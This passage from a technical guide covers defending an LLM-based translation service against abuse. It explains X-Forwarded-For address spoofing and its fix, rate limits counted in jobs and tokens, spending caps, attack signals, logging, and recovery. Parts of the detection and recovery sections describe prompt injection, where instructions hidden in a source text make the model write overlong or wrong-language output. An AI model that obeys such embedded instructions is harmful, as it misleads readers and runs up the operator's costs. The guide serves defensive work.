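LibreTranslate is an open-source translation API that operators can run on their own machines. It doesn't use an LLM but runs neural translation models from the Argos Translate library, as Socket notes, so a flood of requests uses up the operator's computing time without adding to a token bill. Through version 1.9.7, callers could get around its limits by faking their source address. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-57942 Detail* (2026), anyone could escape both the request limit and the bans for flooding, even without an account. VulnCheck's *LibreTranslate* credits George Chen with finding the flaw and rates it 6.9 on the CVSS scale. An attacker could presumably also get someone else banned by using that person's address.

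The flaw involved X-Forwarded-For, a line in the header of a web request. Many websites put a proxy, a server that receives requests and passes them on, in front of the translation software. The software then sees every request coming from the proxy, so the proxy adds the visitor's address to this line. But visitors can write the line themselves before the request reaches the proxy. If a visitor at 198.51.100.7 writes a false address, a typical proxy keeps it and adds the true one at the end:

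`X-Forwarded-For: 203.0.113.50, 198.51.100.7`

Software that reads the line from the left counts this request against 203.0.113.50. The visitor can invent a new address for each request and never reach the limit. Klausen corrected a proxy setting on the Arch Linux project's servers for this reason.

The remedy is a list of trusted proxies, the servers the operator controls. Cendio's *Forwarding client IP addresses* describes the method for a remote desktop program. The software accepts the line only if the request came from a server on the list. It then reads the addresses from right to left and stops at the first one that isn't on the list. Here that is 198.51.100.7, which the operator's own proxy wrote. If there is no proxy, the software should ignore the line and use the address of the connection.

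Visitors can also fake their source address through other headers. If X-Forwarded-For is missing, the search program SearXNG uses the X-Real-IP header and ignores its list of trusted proxies, according to SearXNG's *Source code for searx.botdetection.trusted_proxies*. The operator's proxy therefore has to overwrite both headers on every request, and the firewall should block traffic that bypasses the proxy.

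Operators can also make the opposite mistake of limiting by the proxy's address, which makes the whole site share one visitor's allowance. In *Wrong IP in logs (when using docker image behind nginx proxy)*, people running LibreTranslate found the proxy's address in their logs in place of their visitors'. Any software that limits by address is worth testing with invented addresses, because Fleet, a program for managing devices, had the same type of flaw as LibreTranslate before version 4.80.1, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-46356 Fleet*. The tester sends a different invented address with each request and checks that refusals still begin at the set limit.

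### Counting jobs and tokens

One caller can overload the example service while staying within a limit of 30 requests a minute. If each request brings a new text for translation into 12 languages, the caller creates 30 × 12 = 360 jobs a minute, 4.5 times what the service can finish.

A better limit is based on the spare capacity of 40 jobs a minute. If each account may add 12 jobs a minute, enough for one new text, three accounts at their limit bring the load to 40 + 36 = 76 jobs a minute, just below the capacity of 80. With a bucket of 24 permits, an author can still publish two texts at once, and the four workers finish those 24 jobs in 18 seconds.

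A fourth hostile account would bring the load to 88 jobs and overload the service. New accounts therefore also need a shared limit. If all accounts less than a week old can together add at most 24 jobs a minute, an attacker with 25,000 new accounts can raise the load only to 64 jobs, or 80% of capacity. As with fair shares, honest new users then compete with the attacker for those 24 jobs.

Jobs are still an imperfect unit, because a menu label and a long article each count as one job per language. LibreTranslate's *Releases* lists an option added for this problem, `--req-time-cost`, which lets a slow request count as more than one. For an LLM, output tokens are the natural unit, since they account for most of the time and money. If an average job produces 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost example, the spare capacity of 40 jobs a minute is 40,000 tokens a minute. Translating a 4,000-token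 article into 12 languages takes 48,000 tokens, which exceeds that capacity, but a job limit would count the article as an ordinary text.

The same bucket can measure work in tokens, holding at most 24,000 and gaining 12,000 each minute. A translation's length isn't known until the job finishes, so the service subtracts an estimate when it accepts the job and corrects the balance afterward. It should accept a text whenever the balance is above zero, even if the text takes the balance below zero. Otherwise nobody could translate the 48,000-token article. An author who submits it with a full bucket ends up 24,000 below zero and waits just over two minutes before submitting another text.

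### Limits that providers and forums use

Google Cloud limits its general translation model to 6 million characters a minute for each project. Its translation LLM has a separate limit of 900 requests a minute and no limit on total characters. Each request can contain up to 30,000 characters, so the quota allows 27 million characters a minute. Using the full quota would cost $540 a minute at the listed prices if the translations were as long as the originals. Google sets these quotas to protect its own service, and they are far too high to protect a small customer's budget.

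Customers can lower Google's quotas, but the daily character quota, which is unlimited by default, covers only the general model, so lowering it to control costs does not limit use of the LLM. Lowering the limit on LLM requests per minute does help. A new daily quota can take up to 24 hours to take effect, which is too slow during an attack. Google reports an exceeded quota with error code 403, not 429, so a worker that recognises only 429 may treat it as a permission error.

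Discourse limits background translation differently, by capping the forum's total output instead of each member's requests. The default is 50 posts an hour, or about four each time the translation job runs, every five minutes. A member who writes 500 posts can't make the forum translate them any faster. Discourse support estimates that translating 10,000 posts a year can cost less than $10. At that price, a forum that translated 50 posts every hour would pay less than about $440 a year for 438,000 posts, though the cost rises with the number of languages. The cap controls the bill well but doesn't stop junk posts from using up the hourly quota that other posts need.

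Some services combine a short-term limit with a long-term one. Language IO's *API rate limits and load testing* lists limits of 75 requests a second, with bursts of up to 150, and 200,000 requests a month. The per-second limit protects the servers, but a customer who sustained that rate would use up the month's allowance in 44 minutes, so only the monthly limit does much to contain total use. *Rate limits*, the documentation for a translation tool, describes lower limits for more demanding work. A user can make 600 ordinary read requests a minute but only 60 requests for AI translation, and each project also has a monthly budget.

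### Capping the total bill

A cap on total spending works even when the other limits fail, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. On an ordinary day, the example service handles 40 jobs a minute, or 57,600 in total, which cost about $346 at $0.006 each. A daily cap of $480 leaves room for a busy day. The service needs an atomic counter for this too, and should subtract each job's estimated cost from the remaining budget when the job enters the queue, because the provider's bill arrives long after the money is spent.

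An attacker can deliberately exhaust a total cap, just as they can exhaust the daily budget for anonymous readers, but exhausting the total cap leaves everyone without new translations until the next day. *AJO*, a discussion on Adobe's customer forum, describes a similar effect without an attacker. Ten automated marketing campaigns share a cap of 200 calls a second to an outside system, one of them sends 300, and the other nine get nothing.

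Splitting the budget between groups of callers solves much of this problem. Ecosyste.ms' *rate limiting the right way* (2025) describes a data service that puts callers who give a contact email address in a "polite pool", where response times are more consistent, and everyone else in a common pool. Its heaviest users were making nearly 3 million requests in three days. An unverified email address is enough for free data, but a paid translation service should assign pools based on account history.

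On the example service, the operator could reserve $360 of the daily $480 for established members and leave $120 for everyone else. If the earlier attack of ten texts a minute, at 72 cents a minute, came from new accounts, it would use up the $120 in under three hours. Newcomers would then see new posts in the original language, but established members would be unaffected. If the attacker has taken over established accounts, the limit on each account slows the spending.

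Giving each hour its own share of the budget shortens the outage, because translation resumes at the start of the next hour. But heavy legitimate traffic can use up one hour's allowance while money allotted to quiet hours goes unspent, so the operator might let half of any unspent allowance carry over.

When the cap is reached, only new paid work should stop. Readers can still open every stored translation, and a conventional translation engine on the operator's own machines can handle urgent texts. A site that publishes safety notices or medical advice should translate those pages in advance, from a separate budget that requests from visitors and members cannot use up. With these arrangements, nearly every operator is safer with a cap, because an attacker who reaches it delays some translations by hours, while a single night's attack without one could cost more than the site can pay.

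## Detecting an attack and recovering from it

Rate limits and spending caps contain an attack, but they don't identify the attacker or show which stored translations are false. To find these, the operator needs measurements that reveal unusual activity and records for tracing it to a caller. Most of these measurements also shift when the site itself changes, for example by adding a language.

### Signals and their innocent causes

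| Signal | Attack it may indicate | Innocent cause that looks the same | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oldest job keeps getting older | Queue exhaustion | An import of old posts | Count the waiting jobs per caller |
| More cache misses | Texts or labels varied to force new work | A newly added language | Check whether the misses share one target language |
| High ratio of output to input tokens | An injected request for a very long answer | A new target language that needs more tokens | Compare only within one language pair |
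| Declared and detected languages disagree | Source language spoofing | An app that sends its interface language with every text | Look for one text under many labels |
| Output in the wrong language | An injected instruction | Lists of names, or program code | Read a few of the source texts |
| One caller spends much more | Denial of wallet or a stolen key | A customer launching a product | Ask the customer |
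| More refusals by the limiter | A flood, or someone probing for the limit | A school whose pupils share one address | Count the accounts behind the address |

The age of the oldest waiting job gives early warning of queue exhaustion. A job on the example service normally waits 0.3 seconds. In the attack of ten texts a minute, jobs arrive twice as fast as the workers finish them, so the oldest one in the queue has always waited half as long as the attack has lasted. An alarm set at a one-minute wait goes off two minutes into the attack, when only 160 jobs are waiting.

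If the queue uses fair shares, the oldest job probably belongs to the attacker. Ten minutes into an attack, that job would be nearly seven minutes old, while honest authors would still be waiting only seconds. The operator should therefore measure the age of the oldest job separately for each group of callers.

AWS recommends recording a job's age each time a worker takes one from the queue. But if every worker hangs, no job leaves the queue and the measurements stop, so a separate program should also check the age of the oldest waiting job. The Amazon Builders' Library describes recording the ages of first attempts separately from those of retries, which are old for a different reason. It also suggests counting how often a worker asks for a job and finds none. If that never happens, the service has little or no spare capacity, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. An alarm on the dead-letter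 queue goes off later, because with the retry delays suggested earlier, a job needs at least 11 minutes to fail three times.

Legitimate surges can be very large. Discourse's *Building for every language* (2026) describes how the company turned on translation into English for its own forum in February 2025 and translated old posts at 1,000 an hour, twenty times the software's default. At its estimate of about 0.02 cents per translation with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an hour at that rate would cost 20 cents. With a model that cheap, a flood could stall the queue without noticeably changing spending.

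Such a surge can also last for months. In *Should we enable automatic natural language translation here?*, members of the Julia programming language forum discussed a budget of a million tokens a day. One member thought it would cover new posts but noted that the forum already held 60 million words. Translating those would take 60 days even at one token per word and with nothing left for new posts. Old posts should have their own queue and alarm. Otherwise, the main alarm will go off for two months and people will learn to ignore it.

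A low ratio of output to input tokens can come from failed translations or from language detection. Detection is the more likely cause on a forum that has just turned on translation, because the software mostly detects languages at first, as Discourse staff explain in *AI Translation Progress Graph*. The progress page discussed in that thread caches its figures for two hours because the database query was timing out on big sites. That delay is too long for detecting an attack, so the service should update its counters as each job runs.

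Only long waits for honest users and fast spending justify waking someone at night. The other signals can go into a daily report. A single forged translation won't visibly change any of these signals, so each translation also needs a link for readers to report an error.

### What to log

The service should give each request an ID and copy it into every job and model call the request triggers. A new post on the example service creates 12 jobs with up to three attempts each, so one ID can connect 36 model calls to one author. For each background job, the service should record both the account it runs under and the author of the text, because the account alone would make every job appear to come from the system itself.

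| What the service records | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Request ID, job ID and attempt number | Which request led to this model call? |
| Caller, tenant and author of the text | Who caused the work? |
| Item ID, text version and cache key | Which stored translation came out of it? |
| Declared, detected and final language label | Did someone give a false label? |
| Purpose, token counts and the reason the model stopped | Why did the call cost this much? |
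| Model requested and model that answered | Did the provider change the model? |
| The provider's ID for the response | Which call is this in the provider's records? |

Operators can take several of the field names from *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises software measurements, though it still marks them as in development. The log of wpForo, a forum plugin for WordPress, separates users, guests and scheduled tasks, which makes a scheduled import easy to recognise. OWASP's *Application Logging Vocabulary Cheat Sheet* proposes fixed names for security events, so an alarm can look for one name instead of every developer's own wording.

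Logging risks creating a second copy of everything the site translates, including private text. *Securing application logging*, a standard from the UK Home Office, tells developers to log chosen fields instead of whole requests, responses or queue messages, and never to log keys. OpenTelemetry likewise leaves out prompts and answers by default. It recommends that operators who need them in production store the text elsewhere under separate access controls and keep only a reference in the log.

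Network addresses are sensitive too. SEI's *FIO13-J. Do not log sensitive information outside a trust boundary*, a rule for Java programmers, warns that logging them may break the law in many countries. The service can instead log a hash of each address, keyed with a secret. Requests from the same address still have matching hashes, but someone who steals only the log can't recover the address. An ordinary hash gives little protection, because a computer can hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and look for a match.

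### Discourse's exposed translation logs

Staff on a Discourse forum can discuss a topic privately within it by posting whispers, which only members of groups chosen by an administrator can see, according to Discourse's *Creating a whisper post*. In June 2026, Discourse disclosed that its AI bot's debug endpoints exposed the audit logs of whisper translations. CVE's *Discourse* (2026), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2026-44779), rates its severity 4.3 out of 10. An attacker needed only a low-privilege account and could read data but not change it. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation. OSV's *CVE-2026-44779* (2026) says forum owners need at least version 2026.1.4, 2026.3.1 or 2026.4.1, depending on their release series.

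Neither record gives how much of a whisper an attacker could read. But a database query that Discourse staff posted in *בעיית השימוש לאחר שימוש בתרגום AI* shows that the AI log stores the raw request sent to the model, and a translation request contains the whole source text. Forum owners can give chosen groups access to the debugging tools, and those groups may include people who can't read whispers. The fault is probably that the software checked whether users could access the tool, but not whether they could read the post behind each log entry.

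The public security tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists other Discourse flaws from 2026 that involve logs and stored AI output. A group history log contained email passwords in plain text. Another log displayed old and new settings without escaping them, so a script in a logged value could run in the staff interface. Visitors could also still read cached AI summaries of content that the forum had removed.

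Given these cases, a log viewer should check the reader's access to each source text and escape everything it displays. Deleting or hiding a text should also delete or hide its logged copies. Accounts that can read the log shouldn't be able to erase entries, since an attacker who takes over such an account could remove the evidence. wpForo's log page, for example, has a button that empties the whole log.

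How long to keep the log is harder to decide. *AI Chat Logs*, the manual page for a file service's AI assistant, describes transcripts that only site administrators can open and that the service keeps for 30 days. That limits the harm from a leak, but OWASP cites an annual survey in which companies took around 200 days on average to identify a breach. By then, a 30-day log would hold nothing from the attack. The operator can avoid much of this conflict by keeping text briefly and records without text for longer:

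| Record | Who may read it | Example retention period |
|---|---|---|
| IDs, language labels, token counts and costs | Engineers who run the service | 12 months |
| Source text and output of failed or suspicious jobs | Named administrators who may also read the original | 7 days, or until someone deletes the original |
| Keyed hashes of network addresses | Security staff | 30 days |
| A list of who opened the log | Someone who doesn't use the log | 12 months |

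Discourse has an AI log viewer that only administrators can open, and one administrator reports using it extensively to follow automatic translation. Its settings control how long entries are kept, though local law may require shorter periods.

### Recovering from queue exhaustion

Suppose the attack on the example service lasts 30 minutes before an engineer responds, and the service has neither fair shares nor a maximum queue length. Of the 2,400 waiting jobs, 1,800 are the attacker's and 600 are honest. The engineer can then work in this order:

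1. Stop accepting new translation jobs but keep serving stored translations. The engineer should pause the workers too, because three quarters of their work is for the attacker.
2. Find the source by grouping the waiting jobs by caller. If no single caller stands out, group them by registration date, network or similar wording. Before blocking anyone, check whether a colleague has just imported posts, added a language or changed the prompt.
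3. Suspend the attacker's accounts or keys, then remove their jobs, including any waiting for a retry. Moving the jobs to a separate store makes a mistake reversible. If an honest user requested the same translation, the job stays in the queue without the attacker's name.
4. Restart with the requests of readers who are waiting, then new posts, then bulk work. Reopen the intake at the same time, with a lower limit for new accounts.
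5. Compare the provider's bill with the log.

Removing the attacker's jobs shortens the recovery from an hour to 600 ÷ (80 − 40) = 15 minutes, plus the time the engineer spent on the first three steps. Each minute with the intake closed also postpones about 40 ordinary jobs, which later take another minute of spare capacity to process. Removing the attacker's jobs saves more time in a bigger flood. In an example from the Amazon Builders' Library, messages pile up for 30 minutes at ten times the workers' capacity and then take 300 minutes to clear.

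The third step can be awkward with a ready-made queue. Amazon's SQS, for example, can count all the waiting messages but not those with a particular attribute, such as one caller's ID, so the service needs its own table of jobs. The workers can also check a list of blocked callers as they take each job, and set the attacker's jobs aside without calling the model.

In this example, the workers had already finished 1,800 of the attacker's jobs, which cost $10.80, and removing the rest saved another $10.80. The more important part of the review is checking for charges with no matching log entry, because they may mean that someone is calling the provider directly with a stolen key, which no change to the queue can stop.

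### Recovering from forged or injected translations

False translations stay in the store after the attack ends. The operator first has to close the route the attacker used, or new false entries will keep appearing during the repair.

The next task is to find the affected entries. The cache key helps because it contains the prompt and model versions. In a hypothetical case, an injection worked against prompt 7, and the store holds 60,000 translations made with that prompt. Of these, 9,000 date from the week of the attack, and the job records connect 2,000 of those to the suspected callers. The key contains neither the time nor the caller, so each stored translation also needs the ID of the job that produced it.

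An entry without a matching job suggests that something other than a worker wrote it, as visitors could on sites with GPTranslate. If the attacker forged the source text, the hash in the key won't match any version of the text in the site's database. An injected instruction leaves that hash correct, so the operator has to rerun the output checks for language, length and links. If the evidence doesn't narrow the search, withdrawing all 9,000 entries from that week is safer than leaving some false ones online.

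The operator withdraws an entry by hiding it rather than deleting it, because they may need it as evidence or may have selected a good translation by mistake. The site then shows the original text with a label. The operator should also clear copies in web caches, ask search engines to fetch the pages again, and delete any summaries that another model made from the false text. If a false translation gave readers a fraudulent payment address or dangerous medical advice, the site should also warn the people who may have seen it.

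The operator then replaces every key the attacker could have read, such as the provider's key and the secret for signing requests. Installing the new key before cancelling the old one avoids an interruption, but if an attacker is already spending money with the old key, the operator should cancel the old key first. If a stored translation contained a script, the operator should also log out all administrators and check for new accounts, since the script could have acted with an administrator's rights.

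Only then should the service translate the withdrawn entries again. Each entry is one text in one language, so 2,000 entries need 2,000 jobs, at a cost of $12. With the example service's spare capacity:

`time to repair = entries ÷ spare capacity = 2,000 ÷ (80 − 40) = 50 minutes`

If all 2,000 jobs entered an ordinary queue at once, they would also take 50 minutes to clear, but a new post behind them would wait 25 minutes. Adding 40 jobs a minute avoids that wait but uses all the spare capacity, so any burst of new posts would start a backlog. Adding 24 a minute takes about 83 minutes but keeps the service at 80% of capacity, so it is the better choice unless the site urgently needs the translations. Discourse's hourly limit on background translation works in a similar way, and its default of 50 posts an hour would spread 2,000 posts over 40 hours. Jobs for the most-read pages should go first.

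If the operator has corrected the prompt, its version number changes. The service should still use the old translations that nobody has withdrawn, because otherwise all 60,000 would become cache misses and take 25 hours of spare capacity to replace. It should also check each repaired entry before publishing it, because the source text may still contain the instruction that misled the model.
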